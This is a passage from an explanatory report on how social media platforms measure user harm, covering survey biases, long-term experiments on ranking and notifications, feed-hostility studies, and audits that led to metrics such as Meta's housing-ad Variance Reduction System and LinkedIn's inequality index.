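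People who answer a survey may also differ from those who ignore it. In notes on an earlier internal study of teenagers, Facebook warned that non-response made the results "not generalizable" to Instagram users as a whole. If 7% of teenagers had received unwanted advances, but those teenagers were twice as likely as others to answer, the survey would report 13%. The survey could also report too low a figure if harassed teenagers have quit Instagram. The researchers weighted their data, which can correct for known differences such as country or age but not for an unknown link between harm and willingness to answer.

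These problems distort the reported level of harm more than they distort a comparison between two groups. If live users and the holdout group exaggerate by the same proportion, the survey will still show which group is worse off. The comparison fails mainly when the change itself affects who answers.

### The weaknesses of rule-based rates

YouTube has cut recommendations of borderline videos that it does not ban, but views of those videos do not count towards its violative view rate.

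The rates also change when a company changes its rules. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* reports that stricter rules on gambling content in early 2025 slightly increased the violative view rate, so banning more harmful content made YouTube's score worse. All else being equal, a company with narrow rules will look better, and Media Matters accuses Meta of benefiting from this in its child-safety statistics.

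A change in how reviewers work can alter measured prevalence even when the rules stay the same. The Post Millennial quotes a 2025 report in which Meta said that prevalence had risen for nudity and violent content on both its apps, and for bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to better training and procedures for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples. If reviewers count 5 more doubtful views in every 10,000, a rate of 0.05% doubles to 0.1%. Meta's move to AI labelling could have a similar effect, so readers will need to see the same sample labelled by both methods to know whether a change in prevalence is real.

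Both kinds of measure, as the companies have used them, are also too coarse to judge most single product changes. If a new ranking raised all bullying by 4%, a prevalence of 0.050% would become 0.052%, a difference smaller than the width of the ranges Meta publishes. In a survey, the share of teenagers who say they were bullied might rise from 12% to about 12.5%, but Instagram designed its survey to detect a difference of one percentage point. Detecting the smaller rise would take about 73,000 answers in each group. A platform as large as Instagram could collect that many if it asked everyone the question, though probably not for each of its thousands of tests.

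Meta could measure how much of the harm users describe falls under its rules by asking people who report a bad experience to identify the post or message, then having reviewers check it against the rules. Béjar asked Zuckerberg for this comparison in 2021, and the team behind the older survey had already planned to link users' answers to specific pieces of content.

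## Whether reducing harm costs a company users in the long run

A company that knows how many users a harm affects may still not know how the harm affects its business. Suppose a fix makes people open an app slightly less often in a two-week test, so the company rejects it. If the fix would have led people to use the app more a year later, the company's way of evaluating changes is costing it money, and it would want to correct that without outside pressure. If the drop would have lasted, rejecting the fix was profitable, and the company will probably keep rejecting similar fixes until a regulator, a court or its advertisers give it a reason to stop. Few public experiments have run long enough to tell these cases apart.

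### Ads and notifications

One of the best-described methods for measuring long-term effects on users comes from Google's search pages. Extra ads bring in extra clicks straight away, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, which Google's staff call ads blindness. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain how they measured it.

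Running an ordinary A/B test for longer did not work because the direct effect of showing more ads varies with the season and with other updates to the system, which can hide the slower shift in users' habits. So after one group had seen the new version, usually for about three months, the researchers added a "post-period" in which both groups got identical treatment. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the first group had learned.

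A post-period gives no result until the test is over. To follow the learning as it happened, the researchers ran a second group on the new version and filled it with different users each day, taken from a large pool who otherwise saw the old version. On any given day both groups saw the new version, but only one group was used to it. The researchers tracked ten changes to the ad system this way. In each, users' willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve:

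L(t) = L∞(1 − e^(−kt))

L(t) is the change in willingness to click after t days, L∞ is the eventual change, and k is how fast users learn.

Suppose a new version shows 10% more ads, users eventually become 12% less willing to click on each one, and half of that learning takes 60 days. If the price of a click stays the same, revenue changes as follows:

| Day | Fall in willingness to click | Revenue compared with the old version |
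|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +10.0% |
| 14 | 1.8% | +8.0% |
| 90 | 7.8% | +1.5% |
| 365 | 11.8% | −3.0% |

The company would still see a gain after three months, but by then analysts who had tracked the learning separately could fit the curve and predict the loss.

Google acted on its results in 2011 by changing the formula that ranks ads in its auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad, which gave more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for users and the business, but give no revenue figures. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes a model that predicts the long-term effect from things a short test can measure, such as the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they lead to. With such a model,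 a company doesn't have to wait months before each launch.

In this case Google corrected a measurement error because doing so was profitable. But ads blindness reduces the clicks that Google sells, while most harms affect revenue much less directly.

Facebook's data scientists found a slower reversal when they sent a test group only a few, highly relevant notifications. People visited Facebook less at first, according to the team's post for *Analytics at Meta* (2023). The team suspected that more satisfied users would eventually come back more often, so it kept the experiment running for a year. Visits gradually recovered and then rose above those of users who got the usual notifications. The post doesn't give the number of users or the size of either effect, so it's unclear whether the final gain made up for the earlier loss.

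Later work on Instagram supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Meta (2022) reported that engagement did not decline when it sent substantially fewer notifications and targeted the people whose behaviour a notification was most likely to change. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports a further cut in volume and a higher click-through rate (the share of notifications that people open), but that rate rises almost automatically when a company stops sending notifications people ignore.

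Sending fewer notifications benefited both users and Facebook if the harm was annoyance, but it may not have helped if the harm was compulsive use, because it led people to use Facebook more.

### Demoting clickbait and trashy videos

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes two company experiments that tested changes to what people saw in their feeds and recommendations. The paper reports on a one-day workshop where 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms, discussed 20 propositions about ranking.

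Facebook removed many of the quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users. These terms are scores that raise or lower a post regardless of who sees it. The most important ones in this experiment demoted clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show ads. After a month, the group saw about 0.4% more posts and was more active than other users by most measures, but after two years it was less active.

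YouTube tested demoting videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group.

These results are the best public evidence that a short test can give the wrong result about harmful or low-quality content, but they have weaknesses. The two-year Facebook result comes from a book by Horwitz, and Cunningham and colleagues don't say how large the effect was. The YouTube result comes from a company executive quoted in another book.

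The other propositions have uneven support. Participants generally believed that many kinds of quality score increase retention, but these two experiments are the paper's only direct public tests of that claim. Several platforms said that at least one of their models for predicting users' answers to survey questions about individual posts correlated with long-term retention. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence of this correlation. They state as their own opinion that such surveys and better quality scores are the most promising next step.

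The workshop has much stronger evidence that ranking by predicted engagement makes people use a platform more. When researchers gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. But these experiments don't show that people prefer harmful feeds. Facebook's usual ranking also demoted content from untrustworthy sources, so the chronological feed contained 70% more of it.

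Even a company that would gain from reducing harm in the long run may not wait long enough to find out. Cunningham and colleagues say that teams typically have goals covering six to 12 months. A team with a six-month goal for visits might have abandoned Facebook's notification experiment before the benefit appeared. The people running the evaluations would then have no reason to correct them, even though the company as a whole would.

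### Feeds with less hostility

Clickbait disappoints the person who clicks on it. Political hostility is a harder case because people may respond to it eagerly while saying they don't want it.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this on 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated each tweet without knowing which list it came from.

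The tweets that Twitter's ranking picked expressed more anger than the recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. (A standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary.) Participants wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06, but they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones, by 0.18.

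The study did not test how either list affected use. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own A/B tests, in which engagement ranking increased the time people spent on the platform. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-week experiment in 2023, after Twitter had become X. Switching people from a chronological to an algorithmic feed also raised their engagement, and it moved their political opinions to the right. So people's complaints about a feed are a poor way to predict whether they will use it less.

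In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed participants' X feeds without the company's help. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Americans installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to working with the other party. Posts with at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of the average feed.

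After three days with an unchanged feed, some participants spent seven days with hostile posts moved far down the feed, and saw 91% fewer of these posts than a control group. Their feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, with a margin of error of about two points. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) equates this to three years of change in American attitudes. In a parallel experiment that added hostile posts, feelings cooled by 2.5 points. Participants with the calmer feed also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in a survey afterwards.

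The 2024 draft reported no significant effect on sessions, time spent or the rates of likes and shares. Milli and colleagues cited its result on likes and shares as a sign that a platform might improve its feed without hurting its business. The version published in the journal Science in 2025 is less encouraging. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with the calmer feed spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. A week with a changed feed is too short to show whether the loss would last.

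*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports another, longer experiment, which used an extension to hide toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer ads. The extension hid 6.6% of what users would have seen, according to a 2023 draft of the paper. A platform that replaced this content with something people liked might lose less. Given the YouTube and notification results, use could also have recovered after the six weeks. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that toxic content increases use, at least for a while.

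The longest of these outside experiments had mixed results. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, recruited 9,386 Americans and randomly assigned most of them to one of five new ranking systems on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. One system promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

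Across all five systems, the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, a net decrease of about 15 seconds a day. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking isn't always the best available, even for its own business, since X could have had less polarisation and more use.

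Across the five systems, participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations, so being happier with their feeds overall does not explain why they stayed longer on X. Most of the decline came from two systems, one that added news and one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. The system that demoted insults and outrage reduced polarisation without a significant decline in reported experiences, so it may be a better model for a company to copy.

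Stray and colleagues argue that users adjust to ranking changes in about three months, so six months should capture the lasting effect. But Facebook's notification experiment took about a year to show a gain. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so the experiment that used it would have missed any time that people moved to or from their phones, and it changed the feeds of only a small number of people. If a platform changed everyone's feed, people who post for an audience might make their posts less hostile, and the effect of that on use is unknown.

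### A platform that maximises views and misses value

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) describes engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) uses a mathematical model to show how a company can maximise such a proxy and still serve users much worse than it could. In the model, a user on each visit picks either the best item in a recommended set or an outside option, such as closing the app. Most users prefer popular content and a minority prefer niche content, but the company doesn't know at first which kind each user prefers.

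A simplified example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 90 of every 100 users have popular tastes and the other 10 have niche tastes. The platform shows each user two videos. A popular video is worth one point to anyone who watches it. A niche video is worth ten points to someone with niche tastes and nothing to anyone else.

If both videos are popular, everyone watches one on 80% of visits. If one is popular and one is niche, people with popular tastes have less choice and watch on 75% of visits, while people with niche tastes watch the niche video on 90%. For one visit by each of the 100 users, the totals are:

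| What the platform shows | Views | Value to users |
|---|---|---|
| Two popular videos to everyone | 80 | 80 |
| One popular and one niche video to everyone | 76.5 | 157.5 |
| Two popular videos, or a mixed pair for people with niche tastes | 81 | 162 |

A platform that maximises views on each visit will show everyone two popular videos. It gets 80 views instead of 76.5, and users get about half the value they could have had. The platform never discovers its mistake, because both kinds of user watch popular videos equally often.

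A platform that looks further ahead can show everyone the mixed pair once to learn their tastes. If one visit is enough, it loses 3.5 views in that round but gains one in every later round, so it is ahead after four more rounds. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* similarly finds, in its fuller model, that starting with a mix of popular and niche items brings both value and engagement close to their best possible levels, provided the platform cares enough about the future.

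The model supports the idea that companies neglect users' interests by mistake. But it assumes that users always choose what is best for them from the items on offer, so they never keep watching something they will regret. It also assumes that their viewing never hurts anyone else. The model therefore explains how a feed can be less valuable than it could be, but it doesn't cover harmful feeds.

### Harms that don't drive users away

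The experiments that found a long-run gain in use concerned excessive notifications, clickbait and trashy videos, which most users dislike and can recognise. Google's ad study is similar, although it measured clicks on ads rather than use. Companies have a commercial reason to measure such things over longer periods, and some have done so.

The same reasoning may not apply to a serious harm that affects few people, even if they hate it. Suppose a ranking change raises total use by 0.3%, but each year it exposes an extra 0.5% of users to bullying, and one in ten of them leaves for good. The company loses 0.05% of its users a year, so the losses take six years to cancel the gain. Facebook has run at least one experiment long enough to detect a loss like this. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes using a holdout group there to study the effects of advertising over nine years.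 None of the public experiments followed bullied users for nearly as long.

People sometimes seek out what harms them. Stray and colleagues, in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, ask whether a platform that can infer that someone has an eating disorder should refuse to show them the dieting videos they want. Cunningham and colleagues point out that such videos may be fine for most viewers, and cite work at YouTube on reducing "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who do the most of it. If these users prefer to keep watching the videos, a company that withholds them may lose some of its most active users.

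A successful fix for compulsive use reduces use by definition. The company can gain only if people who spend less time on the app each day keep using it for more years, and none of these experiments ran long enough to test that.

Harm to other people gives a user even less reason to leave. Milli and colleagues built a third list from the tweets each participant most wanted to see. It contained less hostility than Twitter's ranking, but almost all the reduction was in attacks on the participant's own political side. Participants had only about 20 tweets to choose from, so a platform with more tweets might do better. But if users mainly want protection from attacks on themselves, a company that gives them what they ask for will leave much of the harm to others in place. And when a post hurts someone who has no account, the company does not lose a user, even in a long experiment.

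## Which audits of recommender systems led to lasting harm metrics

When a harm doesn't drive users away, a company has little commercial reason to look for it, so the first evidence often comes from an audit. A recommender audit systematically tests what a recommender system shows and to whom, and can be done by outsiders or an internal team. Many audits end as a published paper and lead to no visible change in how the company tests its products. In four better-documented cases, at Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and LinkedIn, a new metric accompanied or followed the audit. The metrics differed in how much the company could be forced to do in response to them and in how long they lasted.

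### Facebook's housing ads

Advertisers on Facebook choose a target audience, and Facebook's software then picks which members of it see the ad, much as a recommender picks posts. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) audited this step and found that Facebook delivered ads to skewed audiences even when the targeting was highly inclusive, and that an ad's content and budget both contributed to the skew.

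The auction that Facebook runs each time it can show someone an ad helps explain how this happens. It scores the competing ads with this formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person does what the advertiser wants, such as clicking on the ad. Suppose an ad for a rented flat has a bid of $2 and a quality score of 0.01, and Facebook predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click on it. Its total value is 0.07 for men and 0.05 for women. If the best rival ad always scores 0.06, the flat ad wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women. A difference of one percentage point in predicted click rates therefore keeps all women from seeing the ad, even though nobody asked to exclude them.

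*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) tested a defence Facebook could offer for skewed ad delivery, that different people suit different opportunities. It paired ads for jobs that need similar qualifications but have different workforces, such as delivery driving for Domino's and for Instacart. Facebook's delivery was still skewed by gender, while the same test found no such skew on LinkedIn.

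The pressure on Facebook came from the government. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development investigated its ad system and charged it with discrimination. Facebook chose to have the charge heard in federal court, so the case went to the Justice Department, which sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act in June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the act allowed and about 42 seconds of Facebook's 2020 revenue. The threat of a trial mattered more than the penalty, because the US attorney in New York said his office would go ahead with the case if Meta failed to show that it had changed its ad delivery system enough.

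The academic audits were probably only one cause of the 2022 settlement. In its announcement, the Justice Department credited the housing department's investigation and didn't mention the audits. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) write in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that journalists, civil-rights auditors and academics together demonstrated the need for change. They also describe an outside audit of a Facebook tool for reaching people similar to an advertiser's customers. Facebook had changed the tool after a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, but researchers found that it still produced biased audiences. The 2022 settlement required Meta to stop using it for housing ads.

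#### The variance metric

Meta also had to build a Variance Reduction System, or VRS, for housing ads. Variance here is the gap between the people who could have seen an ad and those who did, and has nothing to do with the statistical variance in the sample-size rule:

variance = ½ × Σ |share of eligible audience − share of actual audience|

The sum runs over groups, and Meta calculates it separately for sex and for race. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's apps in the past 30 days. Meta weights these people by how many ads they saw. If an audience has as many women as men but the women see twice as many ads, women count as two-thirds of it. Meta measures the actual audience in impressions, the number of times the ad appeared on someone's screen.

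An ad for a flat might produce these figures:

| Estimated race or ethnicity | Eligible audience | Actual audience | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| African American | 12% | 7% | 5 points |
| Other | 8% | 8% | 0 points |

The gaps add up to 20 points, and the variance is half of that, or 10%. If the ad had 2,000 impressions, Meta would have to move 200 of them from white users to Hispanic and African American users to match the eligible audience.

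The settlement's targets use limits of 10% and 5%. This ad just meets the 10% limit, even though African American users got 42% fewer impressions than their share of the audience. A 10% limit also allows Meta to exclude a small group entirely. If African Americans made up 8% of the eligible audience and Meta gave all their impressions to white users, the variance would be only 8%.

In January 2023, the two sides agreed on what share of housing ads had to stay within each limit, a figure they call coverage. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed level. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by the independent reviewer, gives these figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

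| Requirement | Target for April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance of 10% or less | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance of 5% or less | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta doesn't ask users their race, so it estimates race from surnames and local census data. It takes sex from their profiles. When the audience that sees an ad differs from the eligible audience, the VRS changes the bid. In the earlier example, raising the bid for women from $2 to $3 brings the ad's score to 0.07, and the ad starts to win auctions. The software that adjusts the bid uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance to predict whether a higher or lower bid would narrow the gap. It doesn't receive the viewer's sex or race.

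#### What the targets achieved

These targets had more force than a launch-blocking test because such a test checks a product change only once. Meta had to report on the live system every four months, whatever changes it had made, and a court could settle disputes over the data. Guidehouse recalculated the results from Meta's totals for each ad and got the same figures. It also tested Meta's method on ten million invented users. But Meta proposed and pays Guidehouse, which sees no individual records from the live system. Imana and colleagues note that Guidehouse also runs no test ads of its own.

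They ran the missing test themselves. They bought 36 pairs of identical ads, each with a budget of $20 for one day, and targeted them at lists of North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched on the VRS for that ad. None of the ads was actually for housing, because Meta might have rejected an unlabelled housing ad.

In all 18 ad pairs used to measure racial variance, the variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. In 15 of them, the VRS brought it below 5%. The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience from the average delivery of the VRS ads, so those ads may look closer to the target than they were. But the change in who saw the ads doesn't depend on that estimate. For a hair product associated with Black women, the VRS cut the share of Black users in the audience from 60–65% to about 43–44%.

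In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023) announced that Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads. The settlement sets no targets for these categories. When the researchers ran the same hair ad under the job and credit labels, between 55% and 60% of the audience was still Black, close to the result without the VRS. The comparison covers only one ad and three audiences, but the company, the technology and the ad were the same, so it is unusually direct evidence that binding targets change how hard a company works on a harm.

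Meeting the targets didn't necessarily give more people a chance to see an ad. Across the 36 pairs, the VRS reduced the number of people reached by an average of 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. In four of six comparisons with the hair ad, it reached fewer people in both groups. Ebadolahi (2025) illustrates part of the problem in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*. If Meta shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the impressions are evenly split, so the ad can score perfectly.

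Coverage has a similar flaw because it counts an ad with 1,000 impressions the same as one with a million. In a sample of Meta's political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions. If housing ads follow the same pattern, Meta could meet its 81% target for race while leaving most impressions unaffected, though Imana and colleagues don't show that it did.

The extra cost fell mainly on advertisers. A landlord who spends $20 on an ad pays Meta the same amount with or without the VRS, but reaches fewer people with it. Meta had to build the system, and some advertisers may have spent less, but Meta didn't face the direct loss of sessions that stopped other fixes. The cost to advertisers was also avoidable. Imana and colleagues tested an alternative that splits an ad's budget between groups, and it reached more people in every group at a lower cost than the VRS.

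It is unclear whether the metric has outlasted the settlement. Justice Department officials said in January 2023 that court oversight would run until 27 June 2026, and *Into the Unknown* (May 2026), a paper on ad delivery, still describes the VRS as operating. But the Justice Department's web page on the case lists only five reports from Guidehouse, the reviewer. The last, which Guidehouse updated in December 2024, covers the period to August 2024, and the schedule called for reports on at least five more periods. The metric lasted at least three years, but for nearly half of that time the public record doesn't show whether Meta met its targets.

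### YouTube's borderline videos

YouTube's case began with outside criticism. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, built tools that followed the site's recommendations from video to video and recorded where they led. In March 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called YouTube "the great radicalizer" in a New York Times essay, arguing that it kept steering viewers towards more extreme videos. Legislators took up the complaint. But only YouTube had the data to measure how much extreme content ordinary users watched because of its recommendations.

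In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as videos promoting miracle cures or claiming the earth is flat. Outside evaluators rated videos, and YouTube used their ratings to train software to recognise similar ones. The videos stayed on the site, where people could still find them by searching or subscribing.

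In December 2019, YouTube reported that the time people in the United States spent watching borderline videos through recommendations had fallen by an average of 70%, counting only recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. If those recommendations had produced 40 of every 100 hours spent on borderline videos, a 70% fall would remove 28 hours, or 28% of the total. YouTube didn't publish the hours, so outsiders couldn't do this calculation with real figures. Its violative view rate doesn't cover borderline videos.

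In *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) checked the change from outside the company. They trained a classifier to recognise conspiracy videos and imitated YouTube's "watch next" recommendations on more than a thousand popular news and information channels for over a year. Recommendations of conspiracy videos fell sharply in the months after YouTube announced the change, then partly recovered. By early 2020 they were about 40% less common than at the time of the announcement.

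The 70% and 40% figures are compatible because they measure different things. YouTube counted hours watched by real users, while Faddoul and colleagues counted recommendations made to a simulated viewer with no viewing history. Their classifier was also built to detect conspiracy theories, which are only part of what YouTube calls borderline content. Both figures indicate a real reduction, but the outside study also found that some of the early progress was later lost.

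Later work suggests that YouTube's metric misses the heaviest viewers because it excludes subscriptions. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues followed the browsing of about 1,200 Americans in 2020 and found that a small group did most of the viewing of extremist and similar channels. They typically subscribed to these channels or arrived through links from elsewhere. YouTube seldom recommended the channels to people who weren't already watching them. That could mean the 2019 change worked, that the problem had always been smaller than critics believed, or both.

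YouTube has since said it aims to keep views of borderline videos that come from such recommendations below 0.5% of all views. So it kept the metric after the scandal passed, but the company sets the definition, rates the videos and chooses when to publish. It hasn't explained whether a rise in the measure would stop a launch. YouTube may also have found that keeping the metric didn't reduce watch time much. When it tested demoting "trashy" videos, a different category, watch time fell only briefly.

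### Political amplification on Twitter

Twitter audited its own timeline ranking. When it introduced a ranked home timeline in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the old chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), by Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, several of whom worked at the company, uses this group to measure how the ranking affected the reach of politicians' tweets. The group contained nearly two million active accounts, far more than any outsider could recruit.

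The researchers measured amplification, which is how much further a set of tweets travelled among people with the ranked timeline than among people with the chronological one. If a politician's tweets reach 2% of people in the chronological group and 3% of people in the ranked group, the amplification is 3/2 − 1, or 50%. Zero means the ranking made no difference. In six of the seven countries studied, the ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The researchers found no general tendency to favour the extremes over moderates.

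A difference in amplification doesn't prove that the software is biased. One party's politicians may write tweets that attract more replies, and a formula that rewards replies will then spread them further. When Twitter released the results, it said it didn't know the cause. The ranking also indirectly affected what the holdout group saw, because its members still saw tweets by people whose behaviour the ranking had influenced.

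Twitter did the study without an order from a court or regulator. Conservatives often accused the company of suppressing them, and users had complained in 2020 that its image-cropping software favoured white faces. In April 2021, Twitter promised a series of studies of its own algorithms, including one on political content. A team working on the ethics, transparency and accountability of machine learning led the studies.

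The team then looked for a metric that Twitter could compute routinely. In a 2022 paper, Tomo Lazovich, Luca Belli and colleagues compared several measures of how unequally a platform spreads attention among the people who post. One was the share that goes to the top 1% of authors. If 1,000 authors receive 100,000 views in total and the top ten receive 60,000, that share is 60%. Unlike a comparison of left and right, this measure doesn't require labeling people's politics, and analysts can calculate it for each source of recommendations to see which concentrates attention most.

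These metrics had almost no force. The team proposed them as tools for auditing algorithms already in use, and nothing Twitter published required a product team to stay below a given level. In November 2022, days after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter laid off nearly the whole team. An engineer may have kept computing the metrics, but the people whose job was to explain them and use them in arguments were gone. The study had needed a holdout group, access to internal data and permission to publish, and outsiders could not replace any of these once the owner withdrew his support.

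### Inequality metrics at LinkedIn

LinkedIn added an inequality metric without a public scandal. *Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company began to calculate the effect of its A/B tests on inequality between users. The pressure came from inside LinkedIn, where all the paper's authors worked. They were worried that ordinary experiments report averages, which can rise while many users lose out. Checks on protected groups, such as men and women, would not catch every case. For example, a feature might help people with many professional contacts and leave behind those with few, who are not a legally protected group.

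They took their measure from economics, where researchers use the Atkinson index to compare how countries distribute income. For a metric x, such as each user's number of sessions, the index is:

A = 1 − (mean of x^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)) / (mean of x)

The index is 0 when everyone has the same amount and rises towards 1 as a few people take more of the total. The number ε, called inequality aversion, sets how strongly the index reacts. With ε at 0.5, the formula becomes simpler:

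A = 1 − (mean of √x)² / (mean of x)

Suppose a site has ten users who each visit once a day, and two redesigns both double total daily visits to 20. Under the first, everyone visits twice a day, so the index stays at 0. Under the second, two users visit nine times a day and the other eight visit once every four days. If x is a user's daily visits, the mean of √x is (2 × 3 + 8 × 0.5)/10 = 1 and the mean of x is 2, so the index is 1 − 1²/2 = 0.5. An ordinary A/B report would show a 100% rise in visits for both redesigns.

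The index also expresses inequality in visits, the unit the company already uses. Multiplying the total by 1 − A gives the total that, if shared equally, a decision-maker would consider just as good. For the second redesign this is 20 × 0.5 = 10 visits, the same as the site had at the start, so someone with an ε of 0.5 would see no gain from it.

LinkedIn's researchers suggest choosing ε by asking managers about a hypothetical company with a million sessions a week, 95% of them from one half of its users. The company could make the split 70 to 30 but would lose some sessions. The lowest total a manager would accept after the change shows how much they dislike inequality, and an answer of about 750,000 corresponds to an ε of 0.5. This lets a company decide explicitly how much engagement it would give up, which other companies have tended not to do until a launch depends on it.

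An experiment can reduce inequality among the people in it while increasing inequality across the site. If LinkedIn tests a feature only on its moderately and very active members, and the moderately active ones catch up, the gap within the test narrows. But the least active members, who weren't in the test, are now further behind everyone else. LinkedIn's system therefore also estimates how inequality across all members would change if everyone the feature targets received it.

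Saint-Jacques and colleagues applied the method to every experiment LinkedIn had run over about a year, thousands in all. Each month a core team picked out the experiments with the largest effects in either direction, asked their owners what they had intended, and met them to discuss the results. The owners often hadn't intended the effect. In one such experiment, instant notifications of new job postings increased engagement most among people with weak networks. Readers can't tell how large the increase was, because LinkedIn multiplied the published percentages by a random number for confidentiality.

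The process had the middle degree of force. The people responsible for a feature saw the figure and had to discuss it, but the paper describes no level of inequality that would block a release. One promotion of a feature did no harm on average but increased inequality in engagement. It "was eventually canceled", though the paper doesn't say that inequality was the reason.

LinkedIn's inequality index is only loosely a harm metric, because it measures how evenly use is spread across members and counts more use by inactive members as a benefit. Sending new members one or two notifications in their first week reduced inequality and also raised engagement, so a product team would have wanted to launch the change anyway. The metric probably met little resistance because improving it so often served the company's commercial goals. On an app where people worry about compulsive use, the same index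 would improve if a change hooked the lightest users.

In 2020 the researchers said the method was deployed throughout LinkedIn, and they released the code. Public sources don't show whether the monthly meetings still take place.

### Audits that left no trace

Outside audits of Twitter continued after it closed its own team, but they achieved less. In a 2023 study, Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking increased anger and hostility in people's feeds. They also measured which accounts the ranking favoured, by subtracting the number of an author's tweets in participants' chronological timelines from the number in their ranked timelines. Elon Musk gained by far the most. During the study, Platformer reported that Twitter had changed its code to promote his tweets, which he denied. News outlets lost the most, probably because they post so often that they fill a chronological timeline.

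X, formerly Twitter, has shown no public sign of adding a metric for hostility or for favoured accounts in response to the audit. The audit was carefully designed, and newspapers could explain its result in a sentence. But no regulator was waiting for the evidence, the company's owner was the most amplified user, and nobody inside the company was responsible for responding.

The audit of Meta's VRS has also had no visible effect on the metric it criticised. Imana and colleagues recommended counting people reached instead of impressions, setting separate targets for large and small advertisers, and preventing Meta from narrowing a gap by showing an ad to fewer people overall. When they published in June 2025, the settlement's targets were already fixed until the end of its term. Some of the same researchers had earlier found skewed delivery of ads for colleges, but the VRS's required categories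 didn't include education. Meta planned to add insurance and financial products to the VRS in 2025. An advertiser who wants the adjustment for any other kind of ad has to label it as housing, employment or credit.

An audit that doesn't change a metric can still matter. It may influence a later lawsuit, or an engineer may read it and fix something without announcing the reason. "No traceable effect" means that there is no public evidence of an effect, though the audit may have had one inside the company.

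### What the surviving metrics had in common

| Case | Pressure | Metric | Force | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, housing ads | Federal housing officials and prosecutors | Gap between eligible and actual audience | Court-backed targets | In use in May 2026; court oversight was due to end that June |
| Facebook, job and credit ads | Meta extended the system voluntarily | The same gap | No public targets | In use in May 2026, but weak in a small test |
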